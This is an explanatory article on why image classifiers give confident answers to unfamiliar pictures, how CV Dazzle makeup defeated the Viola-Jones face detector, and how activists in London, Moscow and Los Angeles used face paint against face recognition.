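A discriminative model that separates cats from dogs divides the space of all possible pictures, including static, aeroplanes and X-rays, between the two classes. The training loss doesn't depend on where those other pictures fall, because none of them is in the training data. The region for "dog" can therefore be much larger than the part of it that contains dogs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such a classifier may confidently mislabel an aeroplane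 that happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs. A picture of something else can even lie further from the border between the classes than any real dog does, and the classifier may then be more confident about it than about a real dog.

Li and colleagues showed that a network may learn little about anything outside its classes. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The features it computed for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, since training had not required it to tell the two apart. They also gave ImageNet classifiers close-up photographs of striped textures, and the classifiers' confidence scores were distributed much as they were for ordinary ImageNet photographs.

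The choice of training pictures adds to the problem. Wang and Nalisnick note that models trained on carefully selected, unambiguous pictures tend to give high confidence to every input. Each picture has one right label, and the loss always falls a little further if the gap between that label's score and the others grows. The training set contains few pictures for which low confidence would be the right output.

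### Would a model of the pictures themselves help?

A generative model could discount its own label whenever $p(x)$ was low, but these models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar inputs than to inputs like their training data. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025), one of several papers that describe this failure, reports that models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, or on photographs of celebrities gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of picture they were trained on. The effect is strongest when the unfamiliar pictures are simpler than the training pictures. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) still treats this "likelihood paradox" as a problem to be solved.

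A picture can have a high probability density and still be atypical. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each came independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the picture with the highest density would be completely uniform, with the value 0 everywhere. Such a picture would practically never occur. Nearly every picture drawn this way would lie about 55 units away from it, because the small deviations in 3,072 values add up.

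Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that $p(x)$ is not enough to decide whether an input is foreign. That decision requires comparing how likely the input is among foreign inputs with how likely it is among familiar ones, and $p(x)$ measures only the latter. In their example, familiar data are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and foreign data come from one centred on 2. The best model of the familiar data is centred on 0, so it gives −2 and 2 the same density, although −2 is far more likely to be familiar. A model centred extremely far to the left would describe the familiar data very badly, but it would rank the numbers perfectly by how likely they are to be familiar, because its density falls as the numbers increase.

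The logits of an ordinary classifier can also define a probability density over inputs. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax ignores, and takes the sum of their exponentials, $e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}$, as proportional to $p(x)$. This gives the level a meaning if training takes account of it. Ordinary training does not, so, as Marín argues, any success in using the level as a density depends on regularities that training happens to produce.

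Another approach is to classify directly with a generative model, which learns what the pictures in each class look like, $p(x \mid y)$, and chooses the class under which a new picture is most probable. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that these classifiers did better than discriminative ones on several realistic shifts away from the training data. Running them still takes an impractical amount of computation, especially for those based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) tested a classifier built on a different kind of image generator and found no noticeable advantage on most of the shifted datasets. It suggests that diffusion models are robust because they are trained to remove noise, so the advantage may not come from being generative. Converting a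 generative classifier's results into probabilities that sum to one over the classes also removes the option of "none of these" again.

### Confidence far from the data

The borders between classes explain why an unusual picture gets a label, but not why the confidence can approach 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large family of networks, confidence must approach 100% if the input moves far enough from the training data.

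These networks use the ReLU as their non-linear function, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. For any given picture, each ReLU unit is therefore either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the whole network amounts to one weighted sum per class plus a constant:

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

Here $x$ is the list of pixel values, $f(x)$ is the list of logits, each row of $V$ holds one class's weights, and $a$ holds the constants. Inputs with the same pattern of on and off units form a region with flat sides, and $V$ and $a$ change only between regions. Such a function is called piecewise affine. The usual convolutional layers, shortcut connections, and max or average pooling preserve this property.

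The theorem takes an input $x$ and multiplies it by a growing number $\alpha$. For almost every $x$, the softmax value of some class then tends to 1. It has one condition, that no two rows of $V$ are identical in any region. Hein and colleagues call this very weak, since it's hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant. "Almost every" excludes inputs for which two classes tie exactly, and these take up no volume. The proof has four steps:

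1. The inputs $\alpha x$ form a ray, a straight line that starts at zero and goes on for ever. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region can't come back to it. After a finite number of crossings the ray must stay in one last region.
2. In that region the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the class's row of $V$. It is a straight-line function of $\alpha$.
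3. One class has the largest $v_k \cdot x$, and there is no tie except for the excluded inputs. The gap between this class's logit and any other therefore grows in proportion to $\alpha$, apart from a fixed constant that soon ceases to matter.
4. The softmax value of the leading class is 1 divided by 1 plus a sum of terms of the form $e^{-\text{gap}}$. As the gaps grow without limit, these terms vanish and the softmax value tends to 1.

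If a classifier has two classes whose logits in the last region are $0.7\alpha$ and $0.2\alpha$, the gap between them is $0.5\alpha$, so the confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-0.5\alpha})$.

| $\alpha$ | Logits | Gap | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.4 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 7 and 2 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 14 and 4 | 10 | 0.99995 |

Only the input's scale changes between the first row and the last. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a fixed number, which only moves the effect to larger scales. With a divisor of 10, the confidence reaches 0.993 at $\alpha = 100$ instead of $\alpha = 10$. Hein and colleagues conclude that post-processing the softmax values cannot prevent the problem, and that the architecture would have to change.

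Radial basis function networks, which gave no confident answers to noise in the experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, show that another architecture can behave differently. Their logits have the form

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl} \, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

where the $x_l$ are the training inputs, $\alpha_{kl}$ are learned weights and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the response falls off with distance. Far from all training inputs, every exponential is close to zero. All the logits are then nearly equal, and each of the $K$ classes gets about $1/K$.

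Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. Let $A$ be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every softmax value is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the squared distance to the nearest training input is at least

$$\frac{1}{\gamma} \log \frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$, $A = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this comes to about 7, so at a distance of 2.7 the confidence can't exceed 0.11. Because the distance enters through an exponential, even much larger weights would only slightly increase the distance needed for this bound.

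### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues then measured the confidence of ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has photographs in a hundred other classes. They made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training pictures or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.825 confidence on this noise, compared with 0.949 on its own test photographs. The digit network averaged 0.463 on noise and 0.991 on its test images, so how overconfident a network is on noise varies a lot.

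They also optimised noise images to raise the confidence, following the gradient for 200 steps without changing any pixel value by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The resulting images still showed nothing recognisable, but the average confidence was 1.000 for all four networks.

Hein and colleagues tried two kinds of training as a countermeasure. In the simpler one, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), half of each training batch is noise. The loss penalises the largest softmax value on the noise, so it is lowest there when the network gives every class the same value. ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training) searches around each noise image for the version with the highest confidence, then trains on that version. The table gives the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks.

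| Pictures | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Optimised noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

With ten classes, 0.100 is the lowest possible confidence, so both methods worked perfectly on plain noise. Only ACET also worked on optimised noise. Neither method reduced accuracy on the test photographs, and both lowered confidence on house numbers, which the networks had never seen. But the training had practically no effect on confidence for CIFAR-100 photographs. Hein and colleagues observed that confidence is harder to reduce when unfamiliar pictures have a similar structure to the training pictures. The failure on CIFAR-100 is more relevant to someone who uses a classifier on ordinary photographs,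 because a photograph of an object outside its classes is a far more likely input than noise.

The theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET, since they are still piecewise affine. To check this, Hein and colleagues took 10,000 random inputs and looked for the smallest $\alpha$ at which the confidence reached 99.9%. The median for the CIFAR-10 network was 8.1 with ordinary training and 45.3 with ACET. For digits it rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵, which is too large to reach in practice, while for CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9.

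### Real pictures can't go on for ever

Pixel values have a maximum, so multiplying a photograph by 45 doesn't produce a valid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images. They repeated the scaling test with values clipped to the permitted range. If $\alpha$ is 8, about seven in eight uniformly random values exceed the maximum, so the clipped image is mostly white with scattered specks. The same tendency toward high confidence appeared with ordinary training, after which the CIFAR-10 network had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the clipped images, compared with 3.4% after ACET.

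There is also evidence that confidence can fall as inputs become less like the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on inputs such as digits rotated further and further, photographs with more and more noise, and sketches in place of photographs. Across eight datasets, the predictions drifted towards a constant close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input. For a classifier, that prediction is each class's share of the training data, so with ten equally common classes, confidence would drift towards 0.1.

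One explanation is that the features of an unusual input line up less well with the network's weights and shrink from layer to layer, so the constants that each layer adds dominate the logits. In trained networks, these constants alone gave roughly the average prediction.

Both findings can be right because they concern different kinds of unusual input. Hein and colleagues made the input larger without limit, which makes the logits larger. Kang and colleagues kept the input at a normal size and removed the structure that the network responds to. The measurements on noise fit this account. Confidence on noise was 0.825, which is lower than the 0.949 for real photographs, as the drift predicts, but still far above 0.1.

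Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. Adversarial examples produced larger features than normal digits did, and the predictions moved away from the constant. In a network that estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces, blurring the faces moved the estimates towards the average, but adding isolated bad pixels raised them. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. So an unusual input can still contain an exaggerated version of a familiar feature, and then the logits may grow instead of shrinking.

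### Newer networks

The theorem covers only piecewise affine networks, and many transformers replace the ReLU with a smooth function called the GELU, which approaches a straight line on one side and flattens towards zero on the other. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a network of 64 GELU units to compute $x^2$ for inputs between −3 and 3. Outside that range, its output grew roughly in a straight line in both directions and reached about 1,100 at $x = 200$, where the right answer is 40,000. Some units were flat on the left and others on the right, so some kept growing in either direction. The same happened in 14 of 15 networks of various sizes. These networks estimate a number and have no softmax, but if logits grow like this at different rates, the gaps between them grow too and the confidence tends to 1 as before.

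Layer normalisation, a step in most transformers, can limit a network's outputs on inputs far from its training data. The step takes the list of numbers inside the network, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying the list by 1,000 beforehand leaves the result unchanged. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such step anywhere in the network keeps the expected output within fixed limits, however far the input lies from the training data. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. The proof is for fully connected networks of infinite width, trained until they stop improving, but small real networks behaved in the same way. The paper also shows that the limits depend on training, because a network with layer normalisation can have weights that fit the training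 data equally well and still produce arbitrarily large outputs.

If the normalisation comes just before the output layer, the limit doesn't depend on training or on infinite width. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that the features then stay within a bounded region for every possible input, whatever the earlier layers do. A vision transformer that ends this way has bounded logits, so its confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 1, and the conclusion of the 2018 theorem doesn't hold for it.

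Normalising the features limits the gap between logits, but the limit is far too high to keep confidence modest. ViT-B/16 describes a picture by 768 features, and a normalised vector of 768 numbers has a length of about 27.7. If the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, and the features point in exactly that direction, the gap between the two logits is 27.7. The softmax value of the leading class then falls short of 1 by about one part in a trillion. For example, ViT-B/16 classified the nearly black images of Gupta and colleagues with near-certain confidence.

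Rocha and colleagues therefore limit their claim that outputs keep growing to networks without normalisation or a softmax. They accept that other networks' outputs drift towards a constant, and say this may be more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible, middling answer than an absurd one.

Measurements on current classifiers are more encouraging, at least for pictures that still show one of the classes. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three recent models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with three older ones. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the recent models were right more often than their confidence suggested, whereas the older ones tended to be overconfident. On a newly collected set of similar photographs, the expected calibration error rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the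 recent ones. The change of photographs raised confidence relative to accuracy in all the models, but because the recent ones had been underconfident, their confidence moved closer to their accuracy.

Operators can easily remove this caution by accident. Temperature scaling can reduce ConvNeXt's calibration error on familiar photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, but Hekler and colleagues found that such corrections can make calibration worse when the pictures change. On heavily corrupted photographs, temperature scaling left EVA's calibration error 0.034 higher than it was without correction. The results for web photographs also didn't hold for four collections of medical images, on which convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the models were old or new.

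When the picture shows none of the classes, calibration no longer applies, but the gaps between the logits still carry some information. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that, in a classifier built on CLIP, the top logit usually stands out less from the rest for photographs that show none of the classes than for photographs that do. Although this lowers confidence on average, *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) reports that standard models still produce a long tail of overconfident answers on pictures that clearly belong to none of their classes. A user who acts only on answers with more than 95% confidence would discard most of the doubtful cases but still act on some of these overconfident answers.

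## How did CV Dazzle hide faces from early face detectors?

The Viola-Jones detector, a widely used program, found faces by their pattern of light and dark. CV Dazzle used makeup and hair to reverse that pattern, so people could still see the face but the detector could not find it. A fooling image has the opposite effect, because a classifier reports an object that people don't see. The Viola-Jones detector isn't a neural network, and it is simple enough to show step by step why makeup could defeat it.

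### Light and dark rectangles

*Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) described a detector that could search 15 small greyscale pictures a second on an ordinary computer of the time. It slides a square window across the picture and decides at each position whether the window contains a face. The window starts at 24 by 24 pixels, and the detector repeats the search with larger and larger windows to find larger faces.

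The detector checks a window for a face by adding up the brightness of the pixels in neighbouring rectangles and subtracting one sum from another. Each difference is called a feature. For example, a feature might compare a band across the eyes with a band across the cheeks just below. Other features use three rectangles in a row or four in a chequerboard. A small window can contain about 160,000 different features.

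Adding up the pixels again for every feature would be slow, so the detector first computes an "integral image". Each position in it holds the sum of all the pixels above and to the left, including the pixel at that position. Take a patch of three by three pixels, where a higher number means a brighter pixel:

| Part of the face | Pixel brightness | Integral image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forehead | 7, 7, 7 | 7, 14, 21 |
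| Eye | 5, 2, 3 | 12, 21, 31 |
| Cheek | 6, 8, 8 | 18, 35, 53 |

The 31 at the end of the second row is the sum of all six pixels in the first two rows. To get the sum of the last two eye pixels, the detector takes 31, subtracts the 21 above it and the 12 to the left of the rectangle, and adds back the 7 it has subtracted twice. The result is 5, which matches 2 + 3. This method needs only four look-ups for a rectangle of any size. In the same way, the two cheek pixels below add up to 53 − 31 − 18 + 12 = 16. The feature has a value of 16 − 5 = 11, so the cheek is brighter than the eye.

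Now suppose dark paint on the cheek turns the two 8s into 2s. The cheek sum falls to 4 and the feature to −1, so the contrast is now reversed.

### Why a few contrasts were decisive

Viola and Jones used a learning method called AdaBoost to choose a small set of features. It picks one feature at a time, choosing the one that best separates faces from other windows, and gives more weight to the examples that earlier features misclassified. They trained it on 4,916 roughly frontal faces from the web. The first feature it picked measures whether the eyes are darker than the upper cheeks, and the second measures whether they are darker than the bridge of the nose.

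Each chosen feature then casts a yes-or-no vote. If $\varepsilon$ is the feature's error rate on the weighted training examples, its vote has the weight

$$\alpha = \log \frac{1 - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

A feature with an error rate of 0.1 gets a weight of 2.2, while one with an error rate of 0.4 gets 0.41. Features picked early had error rates between 0.1 and 0.3, and those picked late had error rates between 0.4 and 0.5, so one early feature can outweigh several late ones.

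The detector groups these votes into a series of stages, called a cascade, and rejects a window as soon as it fails one stage. The first stage uses only two features, the eye contrasts just described. It passes nearly all faces and rejects about half of non-faces. The second stage uses ten features and rejects 80% of non-faces. Viola and Jones's full cascade had 38 stages and 6,060 features, but most windows fail so early that the detector computes an average of only eight features per window. The versions that Harvey attacked come with OpenCV, a free computer vision library, and have about 20 to 25 stages.

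The share of faces that survive the whole cascade is the product of the shares that survive each stage:

$$D = d_1 \times d_2 \times \dots \times d_K$$

If each of ten stages passes 99% of the faces that reach it, the cascade finds about 90% of faces. If each stage also passes 30% of the windows without faces that reach it, only about six in a million of those windows get through all ten. A cascade needs such a low rate because there are so many windows. Viola and Jones's 130 test pictures contained 507 faces and about 75 million windows.

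Someone who wears makeup benefits from the same multiplication. With 25 stages, a face that has a 99.5% chance of passing each stage has an 88% chance of passing them all. If makeup lowers the chance at each stage to 90%, the overall chance falls to 7%. The detector rejects a face that fails any stage, even if the mouth and chin look ordinary. Viola and Jones observed that their detector usually failed when something covered the eyes, but usually still worked when something covered the mouth.

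Makeup can hide a face without preventing detection in every window. A real face normally triggers several overlapping windows, and OpenCV typically needs two or three of them to confirm a face, as DIS Magazine's *How to Hide from Machines* explains. OpenCV discards a single detection as a false alarm.

### Harvey's anti-face

Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle in 2010 as his master's thesis at New York University. "CV" stands for computer vision, and "dazzle" refers to a camouflage used on warships in the First World War. Its bold, cubist-inspired patterns left ships in plain sight but made their size and heading hard to judge. Harvey wanted to keep computers from detecting a face that people could still see.

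Harvey used a genetic algorithm to learn which contrasts to reverse. This kind of evolutionary search, which Nguyen and colleagues later used to make fooling images, found the pictures that best fitted the detector. These ideal faces were symmetrical, with dark areas around the eyes and under the nose and a consistent nose bridge. Harvey then designed the reverse, which he called an "anti-face".

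CV Dazzle looks combined high-contrast patches on the cheeks with hair styled across parts of the face. Harvey advised using light makeup on dark skin and dark makeup on light skin, and making the left and right sides of the face look different. He warned against ordinary eye makeup because it darkens the area around the eyes and makes the face easier to detect.

Harvey tested photographs of five looks, made between 2010 and 2013, on four of OpenCV's trained detectors, three for frontal faces and one for faces in profile. The only face detected was in Look 1, by the profile detector. He enlarged the search window by just 5% at each step, which gave the detectors many chances to find a face.

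The 15 results on the frontal detectors matter most. Harvey describes the pose in the photographs as similar to that of a passport photo, and a profile detector may well miss a frontal face even without makeup. His table has no results for the same models without makeup, so we can't tell whether the makeup or the pose caused the profile detectors to miss a face.

Harvey also says the looks were designed only for still, two-dimensional pictures in visible light and for one family of detectors with OpenCV's trained settings. Different lighting moves the shadows and can change the outcome. He says other methods, such as neural networks and systems that use several cameras or add infrared, would require a different strategy.

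It is less clear how much of the industry this weakness affected. Viola and Jones compared their detector with several others, including one based on neural networks, so Harvey exaggerates when he calls it the only face detection algorithm of its day and therefore a single point of failure. DIS Magazine reports that Harvey's looks also passed tests on Facebook's photo tagger, Google's Picasa and eblearn, another recognition program, but it gives no figures.

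### Camouflage fitted to the wearer

Feng and Prabhakaran (2013), in *Facilitating Fashion Camouflage Art*, ran two CV Dazzle looks through Sky Biometry, a commercial service, which detected both faces. They also thought the looks were impractical for daily life because such striking makeup makes the wearer memorable. They decided it was enough to hide a person's identity, even if the computer still found a face.

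Their software suggested which parts of a face to disguise, based on the idea from caricature that people are recognisable by their unusual features. It measured the outline of the face, the eyes, eyebrows, nose and lips, and compared them with those in 3,755 photographs. Any part whose size or proportions fell outside the middle half of the range counted as prominent. The program then suggested covering that part, painting it or changing its apparent shape with shading.

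Feng and Prabhakaran tried the suggestions on photographs of 40 celebrities and eight recognition systems. PicTriev, a website that matches faces to celebrities, had the lowest failure rate, failing to recognise 33 of the 40 (82.5%). Two older methods, Eigenfaces and Fisherfaces, failed to recognise all 40.

These figures are weak evidence about real makeup, because Feng and Prabhakaran added all the makeup to the pictures in Photoshop. They also didn't test the same makeup on other parts of the face, so the experiment doesn't show that covering the unusual parts works better than covering any others. Harvey cites their work as evidence that breaking up the oval of the head helps to block detection, but they counted failures of recognition, not detection.

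### Does it still work?

Harvey says the early looks no longer work on current systems, and he has advised against using Looks 1 to 5 since 2016. He estimates that security systems abandoned Viola-Jones between 2013 and 2016. The change was probably slower elsewhere, since *Spoofing 2D Face Detection* (2016) still called Viola-Jones the industry standard. For version 5, OpenCV (2025) moved it from the main library to an add-on and recommends deep-learning detectors instead. The early looks should still work on a camera that runs Viola-Jones, because neither the looks nor the detector has changed.

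On his former project website, *Computer Vision Dazzle Camouflage* (2020), Harvey suggested replacing "Does it work?" with "does design X work against algorithm Y?" He also complained that journalists kept confusing detection with recognition. The early looks targeted only detection, although many activists who borrowed the style wanted to defeat recognition directly. He advised against copying the published looks, partly because pictures of them were probably already in training data. John Magee similarly told *Communications of the ACM* that once people know some makeup breaks a system, its developers can add examples of it to the training pictures.

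Few independent researchers have tested makeup on newer detectors, and their tests were small or weren't designed for camouflage. For *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* (2016), Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie uploaded a picture of a face in CV Dazzle makeup to Facebook, whose detector found the face. The detector missed some faces in such makeup, but they didn't report a success rate.

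Wilber and colleagues' larger experiment used 100 digitally altered photographs of celebrities. Facebook's detector found about 2% of the faces with a thick white bar over the eyes, compared with 21% with a black bar. They suggest that white works better because it removes the dark shadows around the eyes. If so, Facebook's detector also relied on one of the contrasts that Harvey had reversed. Ordinary sunglasses and scarves were much less effective. The detector found 96.4% of faces with sunglasses and 57% to 88% of those with scarves, depending on the collection of photographs.

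Noever and McKee (2024), in *Novel AI Camera Camouflage*, found that a current commercial service, BetaFaceAPI, detected the faces in their examples of CV Dazzle and other bold makeup. They could still hide a face from the service with dark vertical lines through the brow. Removing the lines restored detection, but removing the paint on the cheeks did not. The face was a computer-generated portrait, not a painted person in front of a camera. They left tests on three widely used neural detectors, MTCNN, RetinaFace and YOLO, to future work.

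The best numbers come from a study of people who weren't trying to hide. For *Impact of Facial Tattoos and Paintings on Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021) collected 500 pairs of pictures from the web, each showing a person with and without facial tattoos or paint. They tested two open-source detectors, dlib and the neural MTCNN, and a commercial one. The table gives the share of pictures in which each detector found no face.

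| Share of the face covered | dlib | MTCNN | Commercial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.60% | 1.00% | 0.60% |
| Less than a third | 1.28% | 0.00% | 0.64% |
| One to two thirds | 6.60% | 2.54% | 4.06% |
| More than two thirds | 13.61% | 20.41% | 13.61% |

Face paint can still defeat a neural detector such as MTCNN, but it returned a detection in about four out of five pictures even when most of the face was covered. The failures often involved paint or tattoos around the eyes. A pattern designed to fool MTCNN might work better, because people had chosen these designs for a festival, a football match or their own taste.

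Harvey designed two new looks, 6 and 7, for a 2020 exhibition, and these were meant to defeat neural networks. He says this requires breaking up the geometric relationships between the parts of the face. He has published no detection results for them like those for the first five, so it is hard to judge whether they work. He has since stopped developing the project. Later designs, such as the patterns that Borsukiewicz and colleagues painted on volunteers, mostly target the recognition network rather than the face detector.

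### A missed face leaves no score

A detector that misses a face gives its operator no warning. OpenCV's Viola-Jones function returns a list of rectangles, one for each face it finds, and the list is empty if it finds none. A painted face that passes 24 stages and fails the 25th produces the same empty list as a blank wall that fails the first. The stages compute scores, but the normal output doesn't include them. Harvey extracted these scores to map which parts of a face the makeup had hidden.

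An empty list of detections isn't suspicious in itself, because people take pictures without faces all the time, as Wilber and colleagues point out. False detections are much easier to notice. For his later project HyperFace, Harvey designed a textile pattern in which Viola-Jones detects many faces where there are none, and anyone who looks at the output will see the false rectangles.

Newer detectors do score each face they report, but the scores don't reveal the faces they miss. On the heavily covered faces in the study by Ibsen and colleagues, MTCNN's average detection score was 0.91 out of 1, compared with 1.00 on uncovered faces. That average must leave out the pictures in which MTCNN found nothing, since counting them as zeros would have kept it below 0.80. An operator who monitored only the scores would see a slight drop and not know that MTCNN had missed a fifth of these faces. Some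 of the scores were for other parts of the picture that the detector had mistaken for faces.

When makeup defeats recognition but not detection, the system still has the location of a face and a low match score, which someone can follow up. In 2016, Facebook could ask a user's friends to identify a face that its software had found but couldn't name, though it generally didn't ask if the software found no face.

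## How have activists used face paint against face recognition?

Activists have worn face paint to hide from face recognition, to draw attention to it and to teach people how it works. There is no good evidence that the paint has hidden a protester from the police. It does attract attention, including from the police, who detained a painted group in Moscow in less than 20 minutes.

### The Dazzle Club

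In August 2019, Londoners learned that live face recognition cameras had been running at King's Cross, a district of new offices around one of the city's main stations. Live face recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist while they are still nearby. According to Coda Story, the private company developing the district said the cameras helped police prevent and detect crime, but it later scrapped them.

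Four artists, Anna Hart, Evie Price, Emily Roderick and Georgina Rowlands, founded the Dazzle Club in response. They had begun experimenting with CV Dazzle about three years earlier at Central St Martins, a London art school. Once a month, the club led a silent walk of about an hour through a different part of the city. Anyone willing to paint their face could join. About 19 people walked through Shoreditch in February 2020, according to AP's *With painted faces, artists fight facial recognition tech*.

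The founders didn't all describe the club the same way. Rowlands described it as a movement of resistance against face recognition. Hart told Cardiff Journalism, a student news site, that she thought of the walks as a form of performance and didn't call them a protest. She objected to people having to adjust their behaviour in public because of the cameras. Price told The World that she wanted to know what the police did with the data (*London's Dazzle Club uses makeup to protest police use of facial recognition*). When the pandemic stopped the walks, the club painted faces over Zoom. It ended in 2021.

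### What a phone can test

The walkers tested their makeup by checking whether their phones still detected their faces. They used the camera's face detection or an app such as Snapchat, which has to find a face before it can add a filter. With practice, Roderick and Rowlands could sometimes avoid detection with a few dots and a swipe of paint.

This tests only detection, not recognition, and only by one program, in one light, with the face at arm's length. If the phone finds the face, that is a useful warning, because a police detector may well find it too. The wearer learns much less if the phone misses the face, because a police camera films people as they walk towards it, so its detector gets many tries. Suppose it finds a painted face in only one frame out of five, and the person is in view for 20 frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one detection would be $1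 - 0.8^{20}$, or about 99%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real chance would be lower, but the paint still has to work from every angle along the way.

Rowlands told The World that she would have loved to test the makeup on the software the London police used, but the club had no access to it.

Walking past a police camera wouldn't have shown whether the paint worked either. The system raises an alert only when a face matches someone on the watchlist, and the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, said it deleted all other images immediately. An artist the police aren't looking for will normally trigger no alert even with a bare face, so the lack of an alert isn't evidence that the paint fooled the system. A proper test would put volunteers' photographs on a watchlist and have the volunteers walk past the camera with and without paint.

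Other reports of success have similar weaknesses. The activist Michelle Tylicki told Dazed's *Can anti-face make-up help you evade AI surveillance?* (2025) that she was among protesters who wore such makeup when they occupied an open-cast coal mine more than a decade ago. The police took mugshots and she never heard from them again, but they may not have pursued the case. Laramie, a New York makeup artist, tested a 2021 look on an iPhone's biometrics. A phone has to match faces strictly, because a false match would unlock it for a stranger. It may therefore reject its owner when she wears face paint, even if a police search would still rank her stored picture near the top.

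### The Moscow arrests

Sledui ("follow"), a project by students and artists in Moscow under the artist Katrin Nenasheva, suggested a more relevant test. Its website, *Follow*, sent readers to check their makeup on FindClone, a Russian service that searches for other photographs of the same face. This tests recognition as well as detection. The first participants found that software could still read their faces, and the group admitted that it had no exact criteria for makeup that works. It called the makeup first of all a symbol of disagreement, whether or not it worked.

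The campaign's channel on the messaging service Telegram had just over 240 followers, while Moscow had more than 170,000 surveillance cameras, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Activists Protest Widespread Facial Recognition With Face Paint* (2020).

On 9 February 2020, several members met at noon outside the presidential administration's offices to paint their faces before a march through the city centre. The broadcaster RFE/RL (2020) reported that police detained them in less than 20 minutes. Nenasheva wrote from a police car that the group was still applying the paint when police detained everyone, but The Moscow Times' *Activists Protest Facial Recognition in Moscow* (2020) places the arrests a few minutes into the march. The group cancelled a lecture on evasive makeup that afternoon to protect the people who planned to attend.

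Police could easily notice brightly painted people outside a government building without face recognition. The paint therefore made these activists more likely to be caught on the spot, whether or not it fooled the cameras.

Protesters might still want to avoid identification. In April 2021, Moscow police visited the homes of dozens of peaceful activists in the days after a rally supporting the opposition leader Aleksei Navalny. Amnesty International's *Russia* (2021) reports that the police had used face recognition to identify protesters. To prevent such a visit, face paint would have to defeat searches of recorded footage, and police can repeat those searches with other software or a better picture of the same person.

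### Los Angeles and the turn to clothing

In the United States, the makeup spread largely as advice online. During the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the beauty site Into The Gloss told readers in *The Makeup Disrupting Protest Surveillance Tech* (2020) that the approach was "totally legal". When people in Los Angeles protested in 2025 against raids by ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, users of YouTube, TikTok and Twitter responded with makeup tutorials, according to L.A. Taco's *Can Anti-Surveillance Makeup Protect Protesters from Facial Recognition Software?* (2025).

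Protesters had reason to fear being identified. A Los Angeles police officer told people at the protests, "I have all of you on camera." In September 2025, Dazed reported that ICE had just signed a $9.2 million contract with Clearview AI, a company that compares faces with a huge database of photographs taken from social media and other websites. ICE agents can also scan a face in the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify.

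The tutorials are even weaker evidence than the London phone tests that the makeup hid people from face recognition. They taught a style whose early versions Harvey no longer recommended. The number of tutorials also doesn't show how many people wore the makeup to a protest, or whether the police failed to identify any of them.

In the summer of 2026, attention shifted to "adversarial" clothing, with patterns meant to confuse cameras. *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend*, in The Week, linked the fashion to growing discontent with AI video surveillance. *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) describes a shirt covered in blurry green and pink shapes, which the artist Simon Weckert demonstrated for Koebler. A camera running YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, drew a box around Koebler and labelled him "person". The box disappeared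 when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away.

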